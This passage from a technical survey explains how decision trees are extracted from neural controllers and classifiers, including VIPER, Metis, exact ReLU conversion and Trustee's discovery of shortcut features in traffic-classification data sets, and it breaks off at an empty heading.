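VIPER's weighting reflects the same choice on a smaller scale. The tree learner concentrates on states where mistakes have serious consequences, and the tree may match the network less accurately elsewhere. This hardly matters if the tree will replace the network as the controller, but an unweighted sample would be more useful to an auditor who wants to know how the network ordinarily behaves.

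### Rewards and tree sizes

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on four simulated tasks. These included toy Pong, a simplified game in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play, and half-cheetah, a running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
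| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree and the network both achieved the maximum score on the first three tasks. On half-cheetah, the tree scored about 4% less than the network, despite being by far the largest of the four trees. In the Atari task, the network plays from the screen image, whereas the tree receives a short list of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle. Another program has to extract those numbers from the image, so the tree alone cannot replace the network.

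The weighting made the trees much smaller. To play Atari Pong perfectly, with a reward of 21, DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a reward of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER only 127, about a sixth of what VIPER needed for perfect play.

VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the deep ones are interpretable only in a weak sense. Software can always list the tests that led to an action, but a person could not work through the whole tree unaided. This is a serious fault if the tree is meant to explain the neural controller, but it matters less if the tree replaces the controller, provided a computer can check the tree.

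Bastani and colleagues also trained a decision tree on cart-pole without the network, using fitted Q iteration, a form of reinforcement learning applied directly to the tree. After 200,000 practice runs, its reward was only 104 out of 200. A three-node tree was enough for a perfect score, so the difficulty lay in finding the right tree, which the network made easier. This fits Zhou's view of the network as a tool for producing a good readable model.

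### What can be proved about the tree

A tree divides the possible states into regions with simple boundaries and applies one action or one simple formula in each. This makes it much easier to analyse than a network.

Bastani and colleagues wrote the physics of toy Pong and the tree's decisions as a single logical formula, then used Z3, an automatic solver, to search for a starting position from which the paddle would miss the ball. Z3 found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it, even though the tree had a perfect average over 50 test games. The original network did not fail from this position, so the fault seems to have arisen during extraction. The researchers could not tell whether the network failed from other positions.

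They repaired the fault by adding one test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. In both cases Z3 then proved, in under five seconds, that the tree never loses as long as the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed stays within set limits. Playing test games could not have provided this guarantee, and few engineers could repair a network's weights so precisely.

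The other proofs are narrower. For a cart-pole tree trained to move the cart to the right, Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a simplified linear version of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its target state after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They therefore extracted a new tree from a conventional, non-neural controller and proved that this tree is stable close to the target. This proof shows that software can verify a tree's stability, but the tree did not replace a neural network.

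The researchers had no model of Atari Pong's physics, so they could not prove that the tree wins. Instead, they measured its robustness to small input changes by calculating how far the inputs can move before the tree chooses a different action. This took less than three seconds for each of five states. For a network trained on the same inputs, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. This test shows only that the action stays the same near those five states, and the action could still be a bad one.

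All these proofs are about the tree, not the network it came from. A company that deploys the tree doesn't need a proof about the network. But if the company keeps the network in control, the proofs don't guarantee how the network will behave, because it may act differently from the tree in a state that matters.

Later work applies the same idea to other controllers. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) extracts a tree from a learned heating and cooling controller so that engineers can verify it before use. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracts one tree for each of several cooperating agents. Those trees have about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20, so assurance has to come from the verification software rather than from someone reading the trees.

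### Metis and the cost of running a network

Besides verification, speed and size can be reasons to replace a network. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, developed Metis partly because neural controllers were too slow and too large for the devices that had to run them. Metis converts into trees both Pensieve, which runs in a viewer's browser and chooses the picture quality of the next few seconds of video, and AuTO, which decides how data flows share the links in a data centre.

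Metis follows VIPER's method and adds a pruning step that removes branches of little value. Pensieve's tree, pruned from at most 1,000 leaves to 200, scored within 0.6% of the network on average for quality of experience, a measure that rewards sharp pictures and penalises stalls and abrupt changes. The trees for AuTO had 2,000 leaves each and performed within 2% of the networks. These losses are small compared with the networks' gains over older methods, which were 14% for Pensieve and up to 48% for AuTO.

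The savings were much larger. Pensieve's network adds 1,370 kilobytes to the web page, and these take over nine seconds to load on a typical connection in the test data. The tree adds 0.06 seconds. It also cut the controller's additional memory to a quarter on average. For AuTO, the time per decision fell from 62 milliseconds to a little over 2. On a programmable network card, the tree took about 9 microseconds.

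In AuTO's case, the faster decisions also improved the results. The network was so slow that short and medium-sized flows ended before it reached a decision, so it could manage only the long ones individually. The tree was fast enough to manage medium-sized flows too. Average completion times fell by 1.5% on one set of traffic records and 4.4% on the other, even though the training had not included scheduling medium-sized flows. A fidelity test could not have revealed this benefit, because the network had made no decisions about those flows for the tree to match.

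The trees did less well on another unfamiliar kind of traffic. Meng and colleagues ran Pensieve on a link with a constant speed of 3,000 kilobits per second, where the best choice is always the 2,850-kilobit version of the video. The network chose that version only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between a lower and a higher one, and the tree faithfully copied this behaviour. Simple hand-written rules settled on the right version and gave viewers a better experience.

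As with the relabelled medical records, the tree had learned a systematic mistake from the network. Meng and colleagues reduced the problem by repeating the rare choices until they made up about 1% of the training data. The resulting tree performed about 1% better than the network on average. This new tree was a better replacement, but anyone studying why Pensieve switches back and forth would need the original tree, which led the researchers to the fault.

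None of these tests involved real users. Meng and colleagues tested Pensieve by replaying recorded network conditions, including 250 recordings from a mobile network. For AuTO, they used standard traffic records on a testbed of 16 servers connected by one switch. They acknowledged that how well the trees generalise needs more study, and suggested that operators deploy the trees and measure the results.

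### A live test at Facebook

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, report a test of this kind on Facebook's video platform. Like Pensieve, their network chose the picture quality of each piece of video. They noticed that its decisions followed a nearly linear pattern, so they replaced it with a formula instead of a tree:

target quality = *a* × (predicted network speed) + *b* × (seconds of video in reserve) + *c*.

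The player then selects the best available version below the target. The researchers fitted *a*, *b* and *c* to the network's answers for randomly chosen inputs. They wanted a policy that engineers could understand and check, and that could run in the viewer's browser.

Facebook compared the formula with its existing hand-designed method for a week, over more than 30 million viewing sessions. The formula delivered 1.6% higher bitrates, which make pictures sharper, and 0.4% fewer stalls. On slow connections, where the choice is hardest, it delivered 5.9% higher bitrates and 2.4% fewer stalls. These gains are modest, but the confidence intervals for the bitrate gain stayed above zero throughout the week.

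The live comparison did not include the network, so it does not show how much performance was lost in the simplification. Mao and colleagues measured that loss only in simulation, where the formula's stall rate was 0.8% higher than the network's on average and 8.9% higher at the 95th percentile. The average can therefore understate the loss for viewers with the poorest service. The researchers also trained a linear policy directly, without a network, but it did no better than Facebook's existing method.

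Live tests of extracted policies still seem to be rare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a successful trial in an occupied house, but the controller was the neural network itself, trained on a computer model of the building. The trial shows that a learned controller can move from simulation to a real home, but not whether a tree extracted from it would cope equally well.

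### Do program-like policies generalise better?

Researchers have often claimed that policies written as short programs handle unfamiliar situations better than neural policies do. If this were generally true, it would be a strong argument for replacing networks with rules. However, the evidence mixes programs found by using a trained network to guide the search with programs built without any neural policy to copy.

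Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined both kinds in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. NDPS, a guided method from 2018, searches for programs whose actions match a network's, then adjusts the best candidate to increase both its agreement with the network and its reward. In a car-racing simulator, NDPS programs finished laps on tracks not used in training, whereas the networks crashed on all of them.

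Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, so they halved the reward for speed and trained new, "cautious" networks. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, with the number of cautious networks that completed each new track.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
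| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Most of the cautious networks generalised, and they were faster than the programs on the harder tracks. But the counts exclude networks that failed to learn to complete their training track, which were 17 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg. The experiment shows that networks can generalise on this benchmark, but not that training one reliably produces a good driver.

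LEAPS, which searches for programs without a neural policy to copy, had a similar advantage in a grid world called Karel. Its programs, trained on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells, solved some tasks perfectly on grids of 100 by 100, where networks that received the whole grid as input scored almost nothing. But the programs could sense only the neighbouring cells. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same restricted input, along with its own last action, it scored perfectly on four of five tasks at both sizes, while LEAPS did so on only two. With local input, a policy can learn something like "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size.

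The results were less clear when a car had to leave a parking space narrower than those in training. Two of 30 programs from PSM, another method with no neural teacher, solved all 100 test cases, and none of 15 networks did. On average, though, the networks solved slightly more (18% against 16%). The networks' success rate had fallen from 86% in training. The programs' rate had fallen less, from 26%, mainly because it was low from the start.

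Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs may still have an advantage, and that researchers should look for it in tasks that need structures that are hard for networks to learn, such as a queue of places still to visit. As an example, they built a large maze with few walls. A language model that wrote and revised Python programs produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that solves mazes of any size, while the networks mostly failed even on small mazes. This was a single run, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. Breadth-first search was presumably also in the language model's training data.

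Even a clear win for such programs would be weak evidence about the trees that VIPER and Metis extract, because an ordinary decision tree has no loops or memory of its own and so cannot maintain a queue. Newer studies of directly written programs do not settle the wider claim either. *EliteTable* (2026), which improves controllers by repeatedly editing their source code, provides no matched comparison with neural training. Among neural studies, *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) aims for nearly perfect generalisation on planning problems, and attributes the remaining failures more to how the network represents the problem than to deep learning itself.

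Whether an extracted tree performs as well as the network it came from depends on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) found that trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned about as much reward as their networks on most simulated tasks, but far less on two complex walking and running tasks. On a spacecraft-landing task, the tree did much better than its network, possibly because the network had overfitted. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree earned 23% more reward than its network over 100 held-out episodes and kept the simulated grid running longer, although it briefly overloaded a line in one episode. The held-out episodes came from the same simulated grid, so they do not show how the tree would handle a different one.

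## Exact conversion of a network into a decision tree

The trees that replaced neural controllers only approximated their networks, so a failure could come from the network or from the extraction. For ReLU networks, some methods produce a tree or rule list with no extraction error. It has 100% fidelity and therefore the same accuracy as the network.

### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. If the unit's weighted sum, including the bias, is above zero, the unit is active and passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and passes on zero:

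ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

An active ReLU unit can have any positive value, so the on-or-off assumption of older decompositional methods doesn't hold for it. But for any given input, each hidden unit is either active or inactive, and the full list of these states is the input's activation pattern. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃, and biases *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The output, before any final function such as a sigmoid, is

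*W*₃*A*₂(*W*₂*A*₁(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂) + *b*₃.

While the pattern stays the same, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are constant, so the expression is one linear formula in *x*. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, because each unit's state adds one linear inequality.

A network with *m* hidden units has 2^*m* conceivable patterns, but many never occur. For example, five units that take the same two inputs correspond to five straight lines in a plane. Five lines cut a plane into at most 16 pieces, so at least half of the 32 patterns are impossible.

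Different activation patterns can also lead to the same formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which compares the definitions of "region" in earlier work, includes a network that computes max(−*y*, min(0, −*x*)). The network has seven activation patterns, but the function uses only three formulas: 0, −*x* and −*y*. A tree with one leaf per pattern would have seven leaves, though four are enough to represent the function exactly.

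### From patterns to rules

EC-DT, the exact method that Nguyen and colleagues introduced, turns the patterns into a tree:

1. It puts a test for the first hidden unit at the top of the tree: is the unit's weighted sum above zero?
2. It adds one level for every other hidden unit, layer by layer. In the deeper layers, it multiplies the weights through the units that are active on that branch and sets the weights from inactive units to zero. Every test is therefore an inequality in the original inputs.
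3. At each leaf, the same multiplication gives the formula for the output, which determines the class.
4. It writes each path as a rule and deletes the rule if its conditions contradict one another.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One network that computes XOR adds the outputs of two hidden units, whose sums are *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁.

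| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | None | None |
| Active | Inactive | (1, 0) | *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1 |
| Inactive | Active | (0, 1) | *x*₂ − *x*₁ = 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 |

The first pattern would need *x*₁ to be both larger and smaller than *x*₂, so EC-DT deletes it and three rules remain.

### Fidelity and size on 20 tasks

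Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on 17 public data sets, an artificial task and two parts of a sheep-herding problem. All the networks had two hidden layers of five units. For each data set, they trained 100 networks and measured fidelity on test cases. In the herding problem, a network moves a simulated sheepdog north, south, east or west. They used reinforcement learning to train ten networks to collect stray sheep and ten to drive the flock to a target, and measured fidelity on randomly chosen states.

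They compared EC-DT with several other methods, including C5 (a newer version of C4.5) trained on the network's answers, and their own hybrid, Extended C-Net. Extended C-Net trains a C5 tree to predict the network's answer from the values of the last hidden layer, then uses the network's weights to translate each of the tree's tests into an inequality in the original inputs.

EC-DT had 100% fidelity on all 20 tasks. The following table gives results for six of them, with average numbers of rules.

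| Task | Network accuracy | C5 fidelity | Extended C-Net fidelity | C5 rules | Extended C-Net rules | EC-DT rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 98.86% | 99.95% | 99.96% | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Skin colour | 94.43% | 91.86% | 92.62% | 48 | 8 | 29 |
| Balance scale | 95.12% | 84.64% | 97.52% | 19 | 9 | 20 |
| HIGGS | 72.08% | 84.89% | 86.84% | 86 | 43 | 110 |
| Herding, collecting | not given | 94.16% | 99.45% | 791 | 137 | 232 |
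| Herding, driving | not given | 92.67% | 98.34% | 1,098 | 347 | 282 |

The researchers also pruned the trees. They measured the 100% for the pruned trees on test cases, and the guarantee for every possible input applies only to the trees before pruning.

For driving the flock, the exact tree achieved perfect fidelity with about a quarter as many rules as C5's. C5 tests one input at a time, so it needs many small steps to approximate a slanted boundary that EC-DT can represent with a single inequality. EC-DT's individual rules were more complex, however. They had 9 to 11 conditions on average, each a weighted sum of the inputs, while C5's had between one and seven, each about a single input. On room occupancy, where a simple boundary separates the classes well, C5 came within 0.05 points of perfect fidelity with about three rules of roughly one condition each, so an exact tree adds almost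 nothing there.

Even a small loss of fidelity can matter in a controller. In one herding situation, the flock is roughly north of the dog, and the furthest sheep is on the far side of the flock. The exact tree moves the dog north, which lines it up with the flock and that sheep, while Extended C-Net's rules move it south. Nguyen and colleagues link such differences to the poorer herding of Extended C-Net's rules, even though those rules agreed with the collecting network on 99.45% of random states.

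### An exact copy of an inaccurate network

In the HIGGS task, networks distinguish simulated particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson from those that don't. The networks classified only 72.08% of test cases correctly. EC-DT's trees had about 110 rules with 11 conditions each, about 1,200 conditions in all, and misclassified exactly the same cases as the networks.

This error rate would be a serious defect if a laboratory replaced the network with the tree to classify collisions. It is not a fault if a physicist is using the tree to learn how the network decides, because the rules that misclassify collisions show where the network goes wrong.

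C5's 84.89% fidelity is equally weak evidence of how well its tree would do as a replacement. By the earlier formula for two-class tasks, a tree that disagrees with this network on 15.11% of cases could be anywhere from 57% to 87% accurate. If the disagreements fell at random, it would be about 65% accurate. Nguyen and colleagues did not report the accuracy of any extracted rules, so their results don't show whether C5's less faithful tree would classify more or less accurately than the exact one.

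They did not test noise robustness either. For an exact tree, testing the network would be enough, because wrong training labels would lower the accuracy of both by the same amount. Wrong labels might also change the tree's size, since a network that bends its boundary around mislabelled cases may use more regions. The approximate rules from C5 and Extended C-Net would need a separate test.

The study also had no human participants, so it can't show that anyone understands the network better with an exact tree. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that tests with people are still needed. One of the C5 rules identifies skin in a photograph when blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. The corresponding EC-DT rule has 11 conditions of the form 0.30 × blue − 0.66 × green + 0.32 × red > 4.22. The researchers made such rules easier to inspect by fixing the value of red and drawing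 the regions on a colour map. This works for three inputs, but a plot of two inputs would leave out most of the inputs in a task like HIGGS.

### How the cost grows

Each additional hidden unit doubles the number of conceivable patterns. Nguyen and colleagues timed the full conversion for networks trained on HIGGS:

| Hidden units | Time for full conversion |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.94 seconds |
| 20 | 34 minutes |
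| 30 | 24 days |

Adding ten units multiplied the time by about 1,000, close to the expected 2^10 = 1,024. At that rate, a network with 40 hidden units would take about 67 years.

Explaining a single decision takes much less computation. The software runs the input through the network, notes which units are active, and writes out only the rule for that pattern. This took 0.0035 seconds on average, less than LIME needed, and the rule is exact for every input in the same region. A bank could explain each refusal this way, but it would have to keep the network to find the right rule.

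### A complete list or a shorter one

*NN2Rules* measures what an exact description loses when shortened. The method works on categorical inputs, so its developers, Lal and Mithal, first sorted numbers such as age into three ranges. They trained networks with hidden layers of six and three units on four yes-or-no tasks and extracted every rule that leads to a "yes". They then made a shorter list of only the rules that applied to at least one training case. Any case that no rule covers counts as a "no".

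| Task | Rules in the complete list | Rules in the shorter list | Shorter list's fidelity | Shorter list's fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On adult income, the shorter list is the better explanation for most readers, since it omits 96% of the rules but still reproduces almost all of the network's behaviour. On nursery admission, dropping 38 of 280 rules hardly makes the list easier to read, and the shorter list fails to reproduce nearly half of the network's mistakes. This has little effect on the overall fidelity of 98.5%, because the network is wrong on only 1.2% of cases. A simplified version of TREPAN reproduced 87.5% of the network's mistakes.

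Lal and Mithal suggest that networks often make mistakes on input combinations that are rare in the training data. The shorter list drops the rules that no training case supports, so it can lose the ones an auditor most needs. Lal and Mithal therefore argue that decompositional rules, which come from the network's weights, are better suited to explaining errors.

When a shorter rule list replaces the network, it matters whether the omitted rules made predictions worse. On the car task, the shorter list disagreed with the network on 5.5% of cases. It corrected the network's mistakes on about 1.8% of cases and made new mistakes on about 3.7%, so the error rate rose from 3.8% to 5.8%. On the contraception task, the shorter list was slightly more accurate than the network (65.4% against 64.7%), so it would be the better replacement despite its lower fidelity.

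The complete list is long partly because NN2Rules considers the inputs in a fixed order to save time, which splits some general rules into several narrower ones. A shorter list could therefore still be exact.

### Exact conversion of larger networks

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) extends exact conversion by connecting ReLU networks with a logic in which statements can be partly true. One step of its extraction method replaces the network's ReLU units with units of another type without changing the network's outputs.

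*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, a method that limits the size of the tree by building only the branches that at least one case in the available data follows. For a network with 12 hidden units, a full tree would have about 8,000 nodes, but RENTT's trees had between 39 and 398. Extrapolating from much smaller networks, Monke and colleagues estimated that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

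The largest network with a reported tree size had 96 hidden units and predicted the type of forest on plots of land in the Rocky Mountains. Its tree had the same 88% accuracy as the network, but its 7,638,684 nodes were far too many for anyone to read. The data set has 581,012 records, so the tree had about 13 nodes for every record.

RENTT's trees are also exact in a narrower sense than EC-DT's unpruned trees. Monke and colleagues built them from the training and test data together, and guarantee the same answers as the network only for those cases. A new input may activate a combination of units that no earlier case did, and the tree then has no branch for it. If the network is still making the decisions, the software can add the missing branch when an input needs it. A company that wanted to replace the network would have to keep it to supply those branches. Removing only the impossible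 activation patterns would solve this problem, but would take much more time and memory.

Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees are too complex to understand directly, so they use each leaf's formula to calculate how much every input contributed to a decision. For a network trained to compute the absolute value of *x*, the formulas correctly give a weight of −1 when *x* is negative and 1 when it is positive.

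Monke and colleagues also used the trees to check other explanation methods. LIME and two similar methods, SHAP and BreakDown, should give the same explanation for a network and for a tree that always agrees with it, but on several classification tasks they did not. BreakDown's scores for the two models differed by an average of 226% on the iris flower task and 278% on the car task, relative to the scores' typical size. Monke and colleagues note that very small scores may have inflated these percentages, but they conclude that the explanations depend on how a model is built as well as on what it computes.

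Part of the difference may instead come from the tree's failure to match the network outside the data used to build it. All three methods use only a model's outputs, so apart from random variation they would give the same results for two models that agree on every input. But they also query the model on invented inputs, and a RENTT tree may have no branch for some of these.

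## Decision trees that reveal what network-traffic classifiers learned

The HIGGS networks did badly even on their test data, but several classifiers of internet traffic have scored almost perfectly on theirs and then failed in real use. A decision tree extracted from such a classifier is useful because it reproduces the poor generalisation in a form people can read.

### Shortcuts in recorded traffic

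A traffic classifier examines flows, the packets of data that two computers exchange over one connection. Some classifiers look for attacks, while others recognise a type of traffic, such as that sent through a VPN, a service that encrypts a user's data and relays them through another server. Encryption hides the content of many packets, so the classifier has to rely on their sizes, timing and headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information.

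Companies rarely share real traffic because it is private. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) report in *AI/ML for Network Security* that the public data sets are generally synthetic, recorded on small test networks or heavily anonymised. If a data set's builders launch every attack from one machine, any peculiarity of that machine marks a flow as an attack.

A network that exploits such an accident is taking a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. The two shapes appear in different places in the training images, so the network learns their locations instead of their shapes. When location no longer predicts the shape, the network does no better than chance. Ordinary test data don't expose a shortcut, because they come from the same source as the training data and contain the same accident.

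### How Trustee extracts a tree

Jacobs and colleagues built a tool called Trustee to help network operators find such faults. It needs only the classifier's answers and a set of cases, normally the training data:

1. It relabels every case with the classifier's answer.
2. It draws a random sample of the cases and splits it into one part for fitting and one for checking.
3. It fits a CART tree to the first part and finds the cases in the second part on which the tree and the classifier disagree.
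4. It adds those cases to the data again, so that later samples contain more of them.
5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the *k* branches that classify the most cases.
6. It repeats the whole procedure several times and outputs the pruned tree that agrees best with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30%, 50 repetitions of the inner steps, ten repetitions of the whole procedure and *k* = 10, where *k* is the number of branches an expert is willing to inspect. Metis prunes its trees so that they run well on small devices, whereas Trustee prunes them so that a person can read them.

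For classifiers, they measure fidelity with the F1 score instead of the share of matching answers. For the class "attack", let TP be the number of flows that both the classifier and the tree label as attacks, FP the number that only the tree does, and FN the number that only the classifier does. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is stricter than percentage agreement when attacks are rare. If the classifier flags 10 of 1,000 flows and the tree flags none, they agree on 99% of the flows, but the tree's F1 for attacks is zero. For models that output a number, the researchers use R-squared, which is 1 if the tree reproduces every value and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average.

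A tree's stability is how often it gives the same answer as another tree to the same input, averaged over all the other trees. In 50 single extractions from one classifier, mean agreement was high overall but only about 80% for a few of the trees. Step 6 guards against choosing one of those, although trees that agree may still test different features.

### A VPN detector that relied on file headers

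One classifier that Jacobs and colleagues re-examined is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along its input. It uses 784 bytes of each session to classify the traffic as VPN or non-VPN. Its developers reported precision (the share of flows assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of flows in a class that the classifier identifies) of at least 99.9% for both classes.

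Trustee's tree used only three checks, each on a single byte, and matched the network's output on every test case. The first check was whether byte 49 was at most 17.

The reason was that the data set's creators had stored the two kinds of recording differently, which has nothing to do with VPNs. Samples of ordinary traffic always include an Ethernet header, while about 90% of the VPN samples have none, so from byte 40 onwards the same position holds different information. In most VPN samples, byte 49 is a protocol number, either 6 or 17. In ordinary samples, it is part of the sending machine's hardware address, and its value is usually above 17. Two machines happened to have lower values there, and the tree's other tests classify the few remaining cases.

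To test the diagnosis, Jacobs and colleagues changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. A network that followed the tree's rules would then have misclassified every VPN sample, but the actual network's scores did not change. They then altered longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 95.5% |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 95.5% |
| 32 to 63 | 85.6% |
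| 0 to 63 | 73.4% |
| 0 to 127 | 39.8% |

Altering the first 128 bytes left average recall at 55.5%, little better than chance. The network depended on the start of the file, but it could use many bytes there, so losing three made no difference. The tree had perfect fidelity and led the researchers to the right kind of fault, but it misidentified the bytes the network needed.

Trustee could not have avoided this error, because it uses only recorded cases and, unlike TREPAN, never generates new ones. If several bytes separate the classes equally well in every recorded case, the network's outputs for those cases can't show which bytes it uses. Testing the network on data altered so that these bytes no longer all indicate the same class can show which ones it uses.

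Part of the drop from the wider alterations may be due to how unusual the inputs are, since real packets don't start with 128 random bytes. Still, if the network had learned much about VPNs from the remaining 656 bytes, it should have done better than chance.

### Heartbleed attacks that the tree would have caught

Trustee has also been applied to a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote. A random forest is not a neural network, but it is just as hard to read, and Trustee treats it the same way. The forest was trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used data set with 13 kinds of attack and 78 measurements of each flow.

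In one of the attacks, Heartbleed, the attacker sends a server a short message but declares a much greater length, and a vulnerable server replies with that many bytes, including private data from its memory. Several publications report average precision and recall above 99% on this data set, and Jacobs and colleagues reproduced these results. But their test data contained only three Heartbleed flows, compared with 680,000 of the most common attack, so they balanced the training data by repeating rare cases and retrained the forest.

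The full tree had a fidelity of 0.99, but with 899 nodes it was far too large to read. After it was pruned to three branches, its first test separated all the Heartbleed flows from the rest by checking whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes. When the researchers removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. This total was very long for the attacks because whoever generated them had never closed the connection between messages.

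Jacobs and colleagues then launched 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. This made the total connection time much shorter and left the packet sizes about the same. The forest recognised none of the attacks.

This result confirms that the forest had learned an artifact of how the traffic was recorded, but it also casts doubt on the tree as an explanation of the forest. The new attacks still produced very large packets, so the tree's first test should have caught them. Jacobs and colleagues don't report running the tree on the new attacks, but the forest seems to have relied on timing in a way the pruned tree did not show.

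For Heartbleed, the tree would therefore probably have been a better detector than the forest. Oversized replies are a real symptom of the attack, though an attacker could avoid them by requesting less data. The tree failed as an explanation of the forest on the flows where the tree generalised better, because an operator who read it would have expected the forest to catch the new attacks.

### Single bits and packet rates

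A third classifier, nPrintML, treats each of the 4,480 packet-header bits as a separate feature and uses automated software to choose the model. On attacks from CIC-IDS-2017, its F1 and the fidelity of Trustee's tree were both 0.999. The tree's top tests used bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) explains that the sender's operating system sets this counter to a fixed value, commonly 64 for Linux and 128 for Windows, and each step along the route lowers it by one. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic came from inside. Most attacks came from a Linux machine, but one type, a flood of requests, came from a Windows machine. A few TTL bits were enough to distinguish these machines.

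Jacobs and colleagues removed the TTL bits and retrained the model, then did the same with other prominent features until only one header field was left. The F1 score was still 0.990. This shows that the data set contains many shortcuts, but not which of them the original model used, because the researchers trained a new model in each round.

They also tried the original model on traffic from their own campus, labelled using alerts from a conventional intrusion detector. The model's average F1 was 28%. It recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and only 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open connections. The tree helped explain the missed scans. It identified scans essentially by checking whether the flow had no second packet, which was true of most scans in the training data but not of those on campus. Some of the campus labels may be wrong, but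 that could hardly explain why the model missed every denial-of-service flow.

The diagnosis held up best for Kitsune, a group of autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce normal inputs. The worse they reproduce a packet's features, the higher its anomaly score. Jacobs and colleagues studied recorded traffic that included an attack by Mirai, malicious software that takes over devices such as cameras. The tree, pruned to three branches, tested only how many packets a device had recently sent, and it matched Kitsune's scores with an R-squared of 0.94. In the recording, the attack produced about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic. When they spaced out the attack packets, the scores fell into the range for harmless traffic, as expected from the tree.

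### Why a better tree would have hidden the fault

If an extraction method tested its candidate trees on campus traffic and kept the most accurate one, that tree might be a useful detector. But an operator who took it as an explanation of nPrintML would see sensible rules and might deploy a model that misses every denial-of-service attack.

Fidelity and accuracy hardly conflict on ordinary test data. Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between choosing trees by fidelity and choosing them by accuracy, because the classifiers were right about nearly all the test cases. But the forest misclassified all the new Heartbleed attacks, so a tree could have caught them only by disagreeing with the forest.

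High fidelity also does not show that either model has learned the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found simple models that closely matched a network's numerical predictions but in several cases predicted the true values less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Pruning can also hide faults. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the least used branches often reflect overfitting and can be ignored when explaining a model's most important decisions, but overfitted decisions are still part of what the classifier does. The 899-node tree had 450 branches, and the three left after pruning cover about a fifth of the balanced data. Without the repeated cases, the Heartbleed branch would have been among the least used, and pruning would have removed it.

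The researchers present Trustee as a tool for flagging possible problems that an expert then checks. They also stress that a model may be unsound even if its tree shows no shortcuts.

### Later use and criticism

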